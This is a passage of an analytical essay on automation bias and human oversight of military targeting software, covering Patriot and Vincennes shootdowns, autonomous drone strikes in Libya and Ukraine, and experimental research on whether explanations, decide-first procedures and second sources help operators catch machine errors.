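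In the F/A-18 case, the operators treated the second battery's report as confirmation of the first. How much weight the second report deserved depended on how likely the two batteries were to make the same mistake. They were the same kind of system watching the same aircraft, and without knowing why the first one erred, nobody can say how likely that was.

Friendly aircraft also vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of ballistic missiles. Two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 flights is roughly one in 20,000, but Hawley counts only 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the whole campaign, so 18 per cent of them hit friendly aircraft. The same effect makes most of a detector's flags wrong when targets are rare.

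### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. The plane's course led towards the ship, and its crew did not answer radio warnings. The captain decided to fire about seven minutes after the ship first detected the plane, and nearly 300 people died.

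The Vincennes carried Aegis, which combines radar tracking, computer displays and missile control. Kahn and colleagues, in a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, and that the crew failed to recognise this. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) supports their account of the climb but not of the identification. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who reviewed the findings, noted that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, which the crew had to work out themselves.

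According to the ship's tapes, the system showed the aircraft climbing steadily and above 12,000 feet when the missiles hit it. The aircraft answered Aegis's IFF signals only on Mode III, which was consistent with an airliner but didn't prove that it was one, because a military pilot could use Mode III as a disguise.

The label "F-14" came from a human operator using a separate IFF device. He briefly received a Mode II reply with a code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had set the device to the area around Bandar Abbas, and it did not follow the airliner unless he adjusted it by hand, so the reply may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground there. He announced an F-14, and the crew entered that in the system. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else in the control room questioned the label.

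About half a minute before the captain decided to fire, a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending, though his console would have shown it climbing. Three others supported him, but the investigators weren't sure they had reached this view independently. The officer advising the captain passed the report on without checking his own screen. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he trusted.

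The Vincennes crew relied too much on one machine indication and too little on a better one. People often cite the accident as an example of a crew rejecting a machine's correct output, but there is no sign that anyone read the altitude, distrusted it and decided to overrule it. The petty officer seems to have misread it, and the senior officer did not look. Medical experts suggested that, under stress and convinced they faced an F-14, people may have perceived what fitted that belief, which came from trusting one brief reading on another machine. It would therefore be misleading to call the whole accident algorithm aversion.

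The display made this easier because it showed altitude as a figure on individual consoles, while the captain was watching the gunboats on a large screen. The chairman recommended looking for a way to show on that screen whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude reports mattered. The chairman thought they were unlikely to have decided the outcome, and argued that without the F-14 label the ship would still have treated the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile". General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Both thought the captain's decision was reasonable given what he had been told. The chairman also held Iran mainly responsible because it had let an airliner fly into a gunfight. According to the investigation, the Vincennes had entered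 Iranian waters during that fight.

Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor. The investigation found that it was climbing and inside the corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported. The ship's tapes showed the climb, and statements from the USS Sides, another US warship nearby, supported them. Without the tapes, investigators would have had to rely on the crews' conflicting accounts.

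### How the Army and the Navy used similar machines

Kahn and colleagues show that Patriot and Aegis offer much the same choices. Operators can identify each radar track themselves or let the software do it. The software can then propose targets for a person to engage, or engage them by itself unless a person stops it.

The Army relied more on automation than the Navy did. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because a ballistic missile leaves so little time to decide. But Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in semiautomatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. On the Navy's Aegis ships, several qualified sailors take part in identifying a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that their IFF equipment might be malfunctioning.

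That manual appeared three years after the Vincennes accident, so it is weak evidence of what the ship's crew had learned. It also told sailors short of time to treat a contact as an enemy if it did not give the correct IFF reply. US forces in the Gulf in 1988 were similarly directed to label all tracks from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and Patriot's software counted a missing reply as evidence that a track was a missile. The two services differed in how much they trusted machines, but both tended to treat an aircraft as hostile unless they could show it was friendly.

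Kahn and colleagues conclude that training and policy can make automation bias more or less likely, but that neither service's approach prevents every accident. This is sensible, though a few accidents in two very different conflicts cannot show which approach is safer. Comparing them would require knowing how many times each service correctly fired or held fire.

The comparison with loitering munitions is also limited because the crew that shot down the Tornado and the captain of the Vincennes thought they were about to be hit, so waiting seemed dangerous. A munition's operator is usually attacking something that does not threaten her at that moment. Her army can therefore more easily adopt a rule of not striking when the identification is uncertain. She may still feel rushed if the munition is running out of power or about to lose its link, but if she lets it ditch, her army loses only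 a drone, whereas the captain thought he could lose his ship.

### Libya, 2020

In March 2020, drones that may have included the Turkish Kargu-2 attacked a convoy belonging to the Libyan commander Khalifa Haftar and caused significant casualties. A year later, the journalist Kelsey Atherton wrote in Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* that it was hard to say definitively whether a machine had chosen to kill someone, though many people have cited the attack as the first time this happened.

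To establish that a Kargu-2 autonomously attacked people in Libya, investigators would have to show that one took part, that its users had put it in an autonomous mode, and that this particular munition hit people. Atherton's account doesn't settle any of these points. It also gives no reason to think that the software misidentified anything, since the target was a military convoy. The incident does show how easily people retelling an attack can present a weapon's possible capability as something that happened.

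### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, names them as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times reported on 24 August that the drone had been choosing its final target without a human pilot. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians.

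The drone was a Molniya, a mass-produced fixed-wing model. Russia had already spent months on self-targeting trials with another loitering munition, the V2U, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The V2U has been in combat since February 2025. Ukrainian military intelligence found a small Nvidia computer in one, and investigators later found the same type in Molniyas. Ukrainian officials say Russia has been testing the AI-guided Molniya in Zaporizhzhia since May.

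In their account, operators sent the drone towards the petrol station, and its software was to pick the exact object to hit, probably a propane tank. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's article, lists the evidence. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The fatal one flew in a group of about six, and none of them transmitted radio signals. The computer's contents were unencrypted, so investigators could read them. They found terrain images for navigation and code that showed what kinds of object the drone was trained to attack.

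Each piece of evidence supports a different part of the claim:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna | No operator could steer the drone or abort by radio | Whether it chose an object or flew to a fixed point |
| No radio signals from the group | Nobody was watching its camera picture by radio | Whether the software was selecting anything |
| Camera and small computer | It could process images on board | Whether it used them to navigate, to find targets or both |
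| Stored terrain images | It could follow a planned course without satellite navigation | What it would attack on arrival |
| Code with target classes | What its developers meant it to recognise | What it detected on this flight, if anything |

A drone that only flew to preset coordinates, or one controlled through a fibre-optic cable, would also need no antenna and could keep radio silence, though investigators would expect to find traces of the cable. The code is the best evidence of autonomous targeting, because a drone that only flew to coordinates would not need a list of objects to attack. But the code shows only what the software could do. To establish what it did that day, investigators would need the pictures from the flight and the software's detections and scores, and none of the three outlets mentions any such records.

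It is also unclear how much of this evidence came from the drone that killed people. Some of the drones in the attack failed to explode and stayed largely intact. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two of these, but Meduza notes that the fatal drone's wreckage does not appear in the article. Tom's Hardware reports that investigators read modules from this attack and from intact test drones, while The Insider reports that the computers were in the wreckage of other drones. Drones from the same group probably carried the same equipment, so it is reasonable to infer that the fatal drone did too.

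These outlets all rely on one New York Times investigation, so they don't corroborate one another. The investigation relies mostly on Ukrainian officers, experts and forensic staff, who know the wreckage best but whose country is at war with the one they accuse. Part of their account has outside support, because reporters saw and photographed the computers and Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that they were its Jetson Orin modules. Nvidia could not confirm what software had been running on them.

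Even if every detail is correct, the deaths do not show that the software misidentified anything. People, not the software, chose to send an armed drone to a petrol station in a city. On the way, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The software may have correctly recognised a propane tank and flown badly, or it may not have selected anything yet. A drone on a preset course or a human pilot with a poor video image could have hit the same wall.

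Because the drone had no antenna, nobody could have intervened by radio. A supervisor with a working link might have seen the building, or the people below it, and turned the drone away. This design had no supervisor, so a supervisor's carelessness cannot explain the incident.

### Ukraine's autonomous strikes

Ukraine has also let drones choose targets. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* describes an attack near Bakhmut in 2024 with ten quadcopters that had no link to any operator. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, told *New Scientist* that "everything it sees will be killed". After the attack, Ukrainian operators flew other drones over the area and found that it had hit a couple of Russian soldiers and a truck.

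There is less evidence for this than for Zaporizhzhia. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, calls Kokhanovskyy's statements the only evidence to date that weapons working entirely without people have killed soldiers. The later flights could show what the drones had hit, but not how the software had labelled it or what happened to the other drones. If the software really attacked everything it detected, only the judgement of the people who chose the area protected anyone else in it.

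More recently, Ukraine tested an autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, who was its defence minister until recently. Meduza reports no known deaths from those attacks. His confirmation is better evidence than an anonymous claim, but he spoke in general terms and gave no count of correct and mistaken strikes.

These attacks are hard to reconcile with the defence ministry's ban on fully autonomous targeting. The tests may have been exempt, or the rules may not cover them. It is also unclear how common such strikes are. Meduza writes that both sides have so far used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to a target that an operator has already chosen. UNN's interviewee, however, says that software selects the targets in long-range strikes. The two accounts conflict unless "selects" includes keeping the drone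 pointed at a lorry that an operator has chosen.

### Targeting software in Gaza and Iran

Decision-support systems raise the same question about human approval, although they don't carry out strikes themselves. In Gaza, the Israeli military has used two of these systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants. Early reports claimed that people had only seconds to review each target Lavender produced.

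In their article on the West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues say that claim is probably wrong. Citing a 2024 press report, they write that the use of Lavender instead reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept under Israel's rules of engagement. They make this point in a footnote and call the wider controversy beyond the scope of their article, so the correction deserves serious attention but is not a finding about how individual reviews went.

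The human failure, if there was one, occurs at a different point in each explanation. A reviewer who approves a name after a few seconds may miss an error she could have caught. A commander who accepts a low confidence level has accepted some errors in advance, and even careful reviewers may then pass many of them because the targets meet the official standard. Both explanations could be true. More time for each review would help with hurried approval but would do little about a threshold set too low.

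In the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command reportedly made heavy use of the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven and combines image recognition with other data. Kahn and colleagues write that Maven got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and that it helped the US attack thousands of targets in a short time. When the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven earlier, about 20 people did about as well as a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq.

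The human attention given to each target may not have fallen a hundredfold, because much of the old staff's work may have been finding, copying and forwarding information. A person who no longer has to do that could spend longer on the decision. The figures don't show whether this happened, or whether Maven caused any particular mistaken strike in Iran.

Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument" because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. He added that even when an operator correctly disagrees with the AI, it changes nothing. The pressure he describes resembles what Hawley found among Patriot crews. But his second claim goes too far, since the RAF board thought that a crew who merely hesitated would probably have saved the Tornado. To find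 out whether reviewers in Gaza or Iran changed any outcomes, outsiders would need to know how many of the software's recommendations the reviewers rejected and how many of those rejections were right.

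## Do explanations help operators catch the machine's errors?

An explanation might have helped the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003, for instance by showing that the software had counted the missing IFF reply as a sign of a missile. Engineers can add explanations to image detectors too. In experiments, though, explanations have often made people agree with software more without helping them catch more of its errors.

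### What an explanation can show

A heat map, also called a saliency map, colours the parts of a picture that most influenced the label. Some methods calculate how much the label's score would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. Others cover one patch of the picture at a time and record how far the score falls. An operator could see a red patch at a glance, and if it lay on the mud beside a vehicle, she would have good reason to doubt the label. But a patch over the front of a mislabelled combine harvester would show her only which part of the picture influenced the label, and a correctly labelled tank could produce the same kind of patch.

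Wood repeats an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which heat maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" highlight almost the same parts of a photograph of a dog. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, write that researchers still don't agree on which question such a map should answer, and that the usual tests neglect comparisons between labels. An operator who sees "tank 0.50" and "ambulance 0.45" needs that comparison, because the same patch of hull may support both labels.

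Software can also show the training pictures that most resemble the current one. An operator can compare three or four pictures fairly quickly, and if they all show tanks on snow while she is looking at a wheat field, she knows that the software was not trained on scenes like this one. The software finds these pictures using the network's own internal measurements, but an ordinary detector does not label objects by looking up old pictures, so they are only a clue to how it reached the label. They would also do little to expose a good look-alike, because if a harvester resembles a tank closely enough to mislead the software, pictures of tanks may well convince the operator too.

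A third kind of explanation lists named features, such as "tracks, turret, long barrel". Some models calculate the label from such a list, so the list is a step in the computation, although the network that detects the barrel is still as hard to interpret as any other. Other systems add the list afterwards, and it may have little to do with how the model chose the label. The operator can read a few words in a second or two and check each of them against the picture. If the list includes a barrel and she can see that there isn't one, she has found a mistake, but she may not be able to tell if the vehicle is only a few dozen pixels wide.

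An explanation can also describe what would change the label, for example that the software would have labelled the vehicle a lorry without the long object at the front. Software tests this by altering the picture and running the model again, so the explanation describes the model's actual behaviour. It may still mislead, because a picture with a piece cut out looks unlike anything in the training data, and the hole itself may have changed the label. The operator can read the explanation quickly and knows where to look, but she still has to work out whether the long object is a gun barrel or a grain pipe.

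Confidence scores and "unfamiliar input" warnings immediately show an operator when to be careful, but they don't explain the label. The score comes directly from the model's calculation, while the warning usually comes from separate software. The score helps only if it is calibrated. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), a study of high-stakes decisions, showing people the AI's confidence made them significantly better at relying on it when it was right and not when it was wrong. Written explanations made almost no difference.

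### Does a heat map show what the model used?

Researchers have tested heat maps more than the other kinds of explanation, and the early results were discouraging. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers. This erases everything the network has learned, so a map that shows how the network reaches its output should change completely. Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. Two other methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed the test.

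Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, repeated the test on software that draws boxes around objects, as a munition's software does. They scored how strongly the maps changed when the detector's weights were randomized, where higher is better. One detector scored 7 with all four mapping methods, another scored 5 with all four, and the third scored 1 with two methods and 5 with the other two. They concluded that the choice of detector matters more than the choice of method, though they judged only 15 detections, mostly by eye. An army therefore can't assume that a method that worked on one detector will work on its replacement.

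Passing this test proves little. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe a critique that found the result also depends on the pictures, and that some failing methods passed once researchers had changed them. A more direct test is to delete the highlighted region and see whether the score falls. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Explaining AI-Image Detection* with software that detects AI-made product photographs, and compared the results with a random map's. Of 17 maps, 12 beat the random one on photographs with a small AI edit, and 8 beat it on fully generated photographs. With an earlier version of the detector, which mistook 96 of 100 edited photographs for real ones, none beat the random map.

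*The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) found the same pattern with software that detects faked images and video. Across 20 programs that generate fakes, the detector's heat maps were more faithful for programs whose output it detected better (correlation 0.94). When the detector could not tell real from fake, the maps were unrelated to what drove its score. Identifying vehicles is a different problem, but if the pattern holds there too, an operator would get her least informative heat maps in unfamiliar conditions, when she most needs to know whether the label is wrong.

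The deletion tests have weaknesses too. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes that their results depend on the size of the deleted pieces and on what the researchers put in their place. Some maps also take too long to produce in combat. The one that Kuturin and colleagues preferred took 12.4 seconds, and covering up patches one by one took 44.9 seconds. Speed is probably the easier problem to solve, since *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanations for object detectors, includes a method that needs only 15 milliseconds of computing time, though the operator would still need time to read the map.

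### Can a heat map flag a wrong label?

A heat map could reflect the model perfectly and still be useless for spotting mistakes. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) examined this in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them there, at another American hospital and at two in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a given condition. Between 47 and 66 per cent of the conditions they flagged were absent.

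For each decision, the researchers measured how strongly the heat map was concentrated on the chest rather than the rest of the picture. A munition operator would make roughly the same check by looking at whether the red patch was on the vehicle. The measure hardly helped to tell correct flags from wrong ones. In random pairs of one correct and one wrong flag from the first network's results at the hospital where it was trained, the correct flag had the more concentrated map 48 per cent of the time, no better than chance. It had the higher confidence 65 per cent of the time.

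Combining the heat map with confidence worked almost no better than confidence alone. The researchers could rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 at any site, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For one network, the combination did worse in Hanoi. Maps that concentrated on the chest were slightly more common with wrong flags at the training hospital but more common with right flags in Hanoi, so a rule learned at one site was backwards at the other. Keeping only the more confident half of that network's flags in Hanoi would have cut the share of false ones from 57 to 42 per cent, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps would have cut it only to 50.

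No doctor looked at the maps in this study, and an expert might notice something that a measure of concentration misses. But the maps also located disease poorly. For findings that radiologists had also marked, the brightest point fell inside the correct region 57.5 per cent of the time for one network and 38.1 per cent for the other, while radiologists achieved 88.8 per cent. Chapagai and colleagues also cite a randomised study of clinicians in which explanations did not offset the harm done by a biased model. A red patch centred on the vehicle is probably no reason for a munition operator to trust the label more.

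### When is it worth checking?

People may ignore even a good explanation if reading it takes too much effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is often a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. In a simple version of this account, a person checks when

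$$p \times L > c$$

Here $p$ is the operator's estimate of the chance that the software is wrong, $L$ is the loss she would expect from acting on an error, and $c$ is the cost of checking. Suppose she puts $p$ at 5 per cent, $L$ at 100 and $c$ at 10. Her expected loss from not checking is 5, which is less than the cost of checking, so she does not check. If an explanation cuts $c$ to 3, she checks.

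This assumes that checking always reveals the error. If an explanation exposes only half of the errors, reading it saves her 2.5 on average but takes effort equal to a loss of 3, so she would be right to ignore it. An explanation can also change $p$. If it makes the software look more competent and she now puts the chance of error at 2 per cent, her expected loss falls to 2 and she stops checking, even though checking has become easier.

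Telling the operator the true error rate might help more than any explanation. In the earlier example with 10 targets among 1,000 vehicles, about 68 per cent of the software's flags were wrong. An operator who knew this would put her expected loss without checking at 68, so she would check even if checking meant a loss of 10.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes, in five experiments with 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, and an AI suggested one of them, correctly in 80 per cent of cases. In the first experiment, half of the 340 participants also saw the AI's route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. Seeing the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers in small and medium mazes, but in the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw it accepted fewer. In later experiments, overreliance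 fell further when the explanation was easier to follow, and also fell when people earned more for a right answer.

This is good evidence that explanations can work, and it suggests why many others have failed. In several earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments on judging texts and estimated that people who made full use of the explanations could have been more accurate than with the AI's prediction alone, by roughly 10 per cent in one experiment and 15 per cent in the other.

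But mistakes are easier to see in a maze than in target identification. Anyone can see that a route goes through a wall and is therefore wrong, whatever the AI was computing. A heat map offers no comparable check. A list of named features with a pointer to each probably comes closest, because the operator can look for a feature, such as a gun barrel, herself.

An operator may not have time to check the machine's identification. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, write that when a task demands more than people can process, they may accept a model's output without verifying it. During the final approach, the target may get away or the radio link may fail while the operator checks, so reading an explanation that would take little effort at a desk can be risky.

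### A test with drone security alerts

In the experiment closest to drones, *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people to audit 20 alerts from software that looks for cyberattacks on a drone's network, such as attempts to flood it with traffic. The software was right about 14 alerts and wrong about 6. One group saw only the software's verdicts. A second had a dashboard with several explanations, including which measurements had influenced a verdict and what changes would have reversed it. A third could ask a chatbot about the same explanations. The researchers recorded each participant's answers before and after they used the interface.

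| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Wrong first answers corrected when the software was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Right first answers kept when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct final answers | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy, but a participant who accepted all of the software's verdicts would have scored 70 per cent. The chatbot group did about as well as that, and the dashboard group only slightly better. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from people deferring more to software that was better at the task than they were. The third row of the table shows that people with explanations also gave up far more of their right answers when the software was wrong.

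That row may overstate the harm. If each answer was a simple yes or no, the agreement and accuracy figures imply that the dashboard group accepted about 93 per cent of the right verdicts and 70 per cent of the wrong ones, compared with about 76 and 70 per cent in the group without explanations. The dashboard would then have helped people accept right verdicts without leading them to accept more wrong ones, which is hard to reconcile with a fall from 57 to 29 per cent. The researchers may have counted participants who never had a right answer to defend as zero, but this is a guess. The chatbot group did worse by either measure, accepting up to 80 per cent of the wrong verdicts.

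Participants nevertheless rated the chatbot's explanations slightly higher than the dashboard's (4.10 versus 3.90). Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers made the advice easier to accept and the uncertainty less noticeable. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes earlier research that fits this suggestion, in which people believed plausible written explanations without examining them closely. The paper proposes showing supportive explanations only when a user's trust is low.

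The task is very different from approving a strike. Participants needed experience with AI or machine learning, but the researchers don't describe them as drone crews. They audited alerts after the event, using tables of network and flight data, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Each group had only about 19 people. A munition operator watches a moving picture, has a few seconds to decide and has no reason to use a chatbot. The finding most likely to apply to these operators is that people can like an explanation and agree with the software more without getting better at noticing its mistakes.

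### Is it good if people accept more advice?

The same rise in acceptance can help in some settings and do harm in others. Researchers sometimes count it as a success, particularly if people had shown algorithm aversion, as the Israeli personnel did.

Suppose an explanation leads an operator to approve an extra 10 per cent of both the correct and the incorrect flags. If 10 of 1,000 vehicles are targets, she approves about one more target and two more vehicles that aren't. If 400 are targets, she approves 38 more targets and about one more vehicle that isn't. She is no better at telling correct flags from incorrect ones in either case, but a commander might be horrified by the first result and pleased with the second.

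Accuracy can hide this too, because when software is better than the people using it, anything that makes them defer more will raise their score, even an explanation with no information in it. Vasconcelos and colleagues make this point about earlier studies. To avoid the problem, they set their own AI's accuracy close to that of people working alone. If the advice were right only half the time, as in the experiment with the robot adviser, the same persuasive explanation would have done harm.

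*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) tested explanations made of named features, some of which participants could correct. Among lay people, making corrections brought their answers closer to the model's, but it did not significantly improve their accuracy and could lead them to trust the model too much. In a separate study, experts scored 75 per cent with features they could correct and 81.7 per cent when they also had heat maps, but there were too few experts to rule out chance.

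To find out whether explanations help munition operators catch errors, testers would have to compare operators who see a label and an explanation with operators who see only the label, and report the results for right and wrong labels separately. If the explanation leads operators to approve both kinds of label more often, it has made the software more persuasive without helping them catch its errors, which is a poor reason to add the explanation to a weapon.

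### Wood's objection, and who can use an explanation

The International Committee of the Red Cross and the US Department of Defense both consider explainability important to using AI responsibly in war. Wood thinks this emphasis could backfire. An army might field a weapon just because it offers explanations, even though nobody on the crew knows it well enough to recognise when it is about to go wrong. Commanders might also assume that anyone trained on one explainable system can operate another. And a soldier who has seen a system perform well may start to read its explanations as justifications.

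Wood doesn't expect better design to solve this entirely. An explanation short enough to read in combat leaves out many of the factors behind the label, and a full one would take too long and perhaps require an engineer. He gives the example of his dog, Buddy, who has at least six kinds of sniffing. Wood can describe them all, but telling a stranger that Buddy sniffs faster when he has found food helps little if the stranger doesn't know how fast Buddy normally sniffs. Similarly, an operator may need long experience with a detector before its explanations help her much.

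No experiment has tested Wood's prediction about how armies will behave. The evidence for a similar effect on individuals is better, since the chatbot users gave up most of their right answers when the software was wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) found that language models checking computer code accepted false assurances more readily than false alarms, though people who review weapons may not share that weakness.

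People other than operators may also need explanations, as Wood largely accepts for designers and troubleshooters. Reviewers can look at heat maps for thousands of test pictures. One red patch on a snowbank may mean nothing, but hundreds would suggest that the detector has learned to use snow to identify targets. Chapagai and colleagues found that heat maps changed on average when the networks were used at a new hospital. An army might therefore also use heat maps to detect a change in conditions, though not to tell whether the labels had become less reliable. A commander who never sees a heat map could still benefit from the review if it led to an instruction not to launch over melting snow.

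An investigator has time to wait 45 seconds for a heat map and to try several methods. If the pictures from the flight survived, she should rerun the detector on them with parts removed and give the results more weight than a single heat map, because the strike may have happened in conditions where the detector was weak and its heat maps meant little.

Reviewers can also be falsely reassured, and Wood's tick-box is probably most likely to appear here. A sensible-looking heat map in a supplier's report may come from a method that would produce much the same map for an untrained network. Before accepting the map, reviewers could ask for the random-weights test on that detector and for examples of errors that the explanations helped testers find.

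## What else can reduce overreliance?

Explanations give the operator more to look at after the software has labelled a vehicle. An army can also make her judge the vehicle before she sees the label, or restrict the munition so that it can do less if she judges badly. Most of the evidence for these measures comes from medicine and laboratory tasks, so it applies only loosely to munitions.

### Judging before seeing the label

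Normally the operator sees a box labelled "tank" and confirms or rejects it. The label can act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. In a decide-first procedure, the operator sees the vehicle without a label and records her own identification before seeing the software's. This is one kind of cognitive forcing, which means making people think before they can accept advice.

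*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three cognitive forcing designs with two simple kinds of explanation in an experiment with 199 people. The forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance, but people who like effortful thinking benefited most.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, found that the benefit of judging before seeing an AI's assessment may not last. They asked 150 people to judge from witness statements whether defendants were guilty. Each person judged three cases, and a supposed AI was wrong about the last. Of those who judged that case before seeing the AI's assessment, 66.2 per cent were right, compared with 36.8 per cent of those who had already seen it. But when the first group then saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or change their answer, only 43.2 per cent were right,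 which was not significantly better than the 34.2 per cent in the other group. A larger experiment with 260 people had similar results.

Of the 74 people who judged first, only 10 ended up agreeing with the AI, while 32 chose the middle option, a "medium" probability of guilt. The experiment counted "medium" as an error, but an operator who is unsure can decline to strike. An army could also forbid a strike whenever the operator's first answer was "not a target", even if she changes her mind after seeing the label.

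That rule would lose real targets when she is wrong and the software is right. In the smaller experiment, 35.1 per cent of the people who judged first were right about both cases that the AI got right, compared with 63.2 per cent of those who saw its assessment first. The larger experiment found no significant difference.

Hiding the label completely is also difficult. If the software asks the operator only about vehicles it has flagged, she can infer the label from being asked. Designers could mix in unflagged vehicles, but adding an equal number would double her work.

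Other results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective designs frustrating, and that too much friction can make them perform worse. An annoyed operator might enter any answer to see the machine's label.

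The procedure also takes time. Americans for Responsible Innovation writes that people need about three seconds to form a minimal picture of a situation and keep improving it until about seven seconds. It bases this partly on research with drivers of automated cars. The group's proposed five-second minimum would leave little time for two separate judgements.

### A second source

An army can require a second source to confirm the software's label. In the earlier example of 1,000 vehicles, the software flagged on average 9.5 targets and 19.8 other vehicles. Suppose a second source confirms 90 per cent of real targets and wrongly confirms 10 per cent of other vehicles. If its mistakes are unrelated to the software's, it confirms about 8.6 of the flagged targets and 2 of the other vehicles. Targets then make up 81 per cent of the confirmed vehicles, compared with 32 per cent of all flagged vehicles.

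If the second source is a copy of the same model given the same picture, it repeats every mistake, and the share stays at 32 per cent. A different model using the same camera may do a little better, but a harvester that looks like a tank in a few dozen pixels can mislead both models and a colleague looking at the same screen. A second camera with the same model gives a new angle, but if the model has learned to associate muddy ground with tanks, it may make the same mistake from both angles.

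*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* points out that, in eye screening, having a senior reader settle disagreements between people and software can correct the software's errors only when the human readers don't share them. For the same reason, a munition's second source should rely on evidence that its software doesn't use, such as a scout's report or a radio signal from the vehicle.

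A good check may not make up for a poor first reading. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, either software or a radiologist read each scan first, and another radiologist read it second. The odds of a correct final decision after a wrong first reading were about twice as high if the software had made the mistake. But final accuracy was lower when the software read first (80.8 per cent) than when a radiologist did (85.0 per cent), because the software raised more false alarms. The paper also cites a trial in which replacing one of two radiologists with software increased disputed cases by 38 per cent. With a munition, someone would have to settle each dispute while the weapon circled and used up its power.

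### Practising on wrong labels

Trainers can put wrong labels into a simulator and tell the operator afterwards which ones she missed. This shows her what plausible errors look like. It also corrects the inflated impression of the machine's accuracy that she gets in the field, where nobody may tell her about the mistakes she approved.

The evidence for this is indirect. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments in which most of the 616 participants first classified tissue samples with an AI's help, and then all of them did so alone. A warning about AI errors reduced the bias that people picked up from the AI. The Australian cadets, who also knew that labels might be wrong, were not detectably misled by them. But a warning prepares people much less than practice does.

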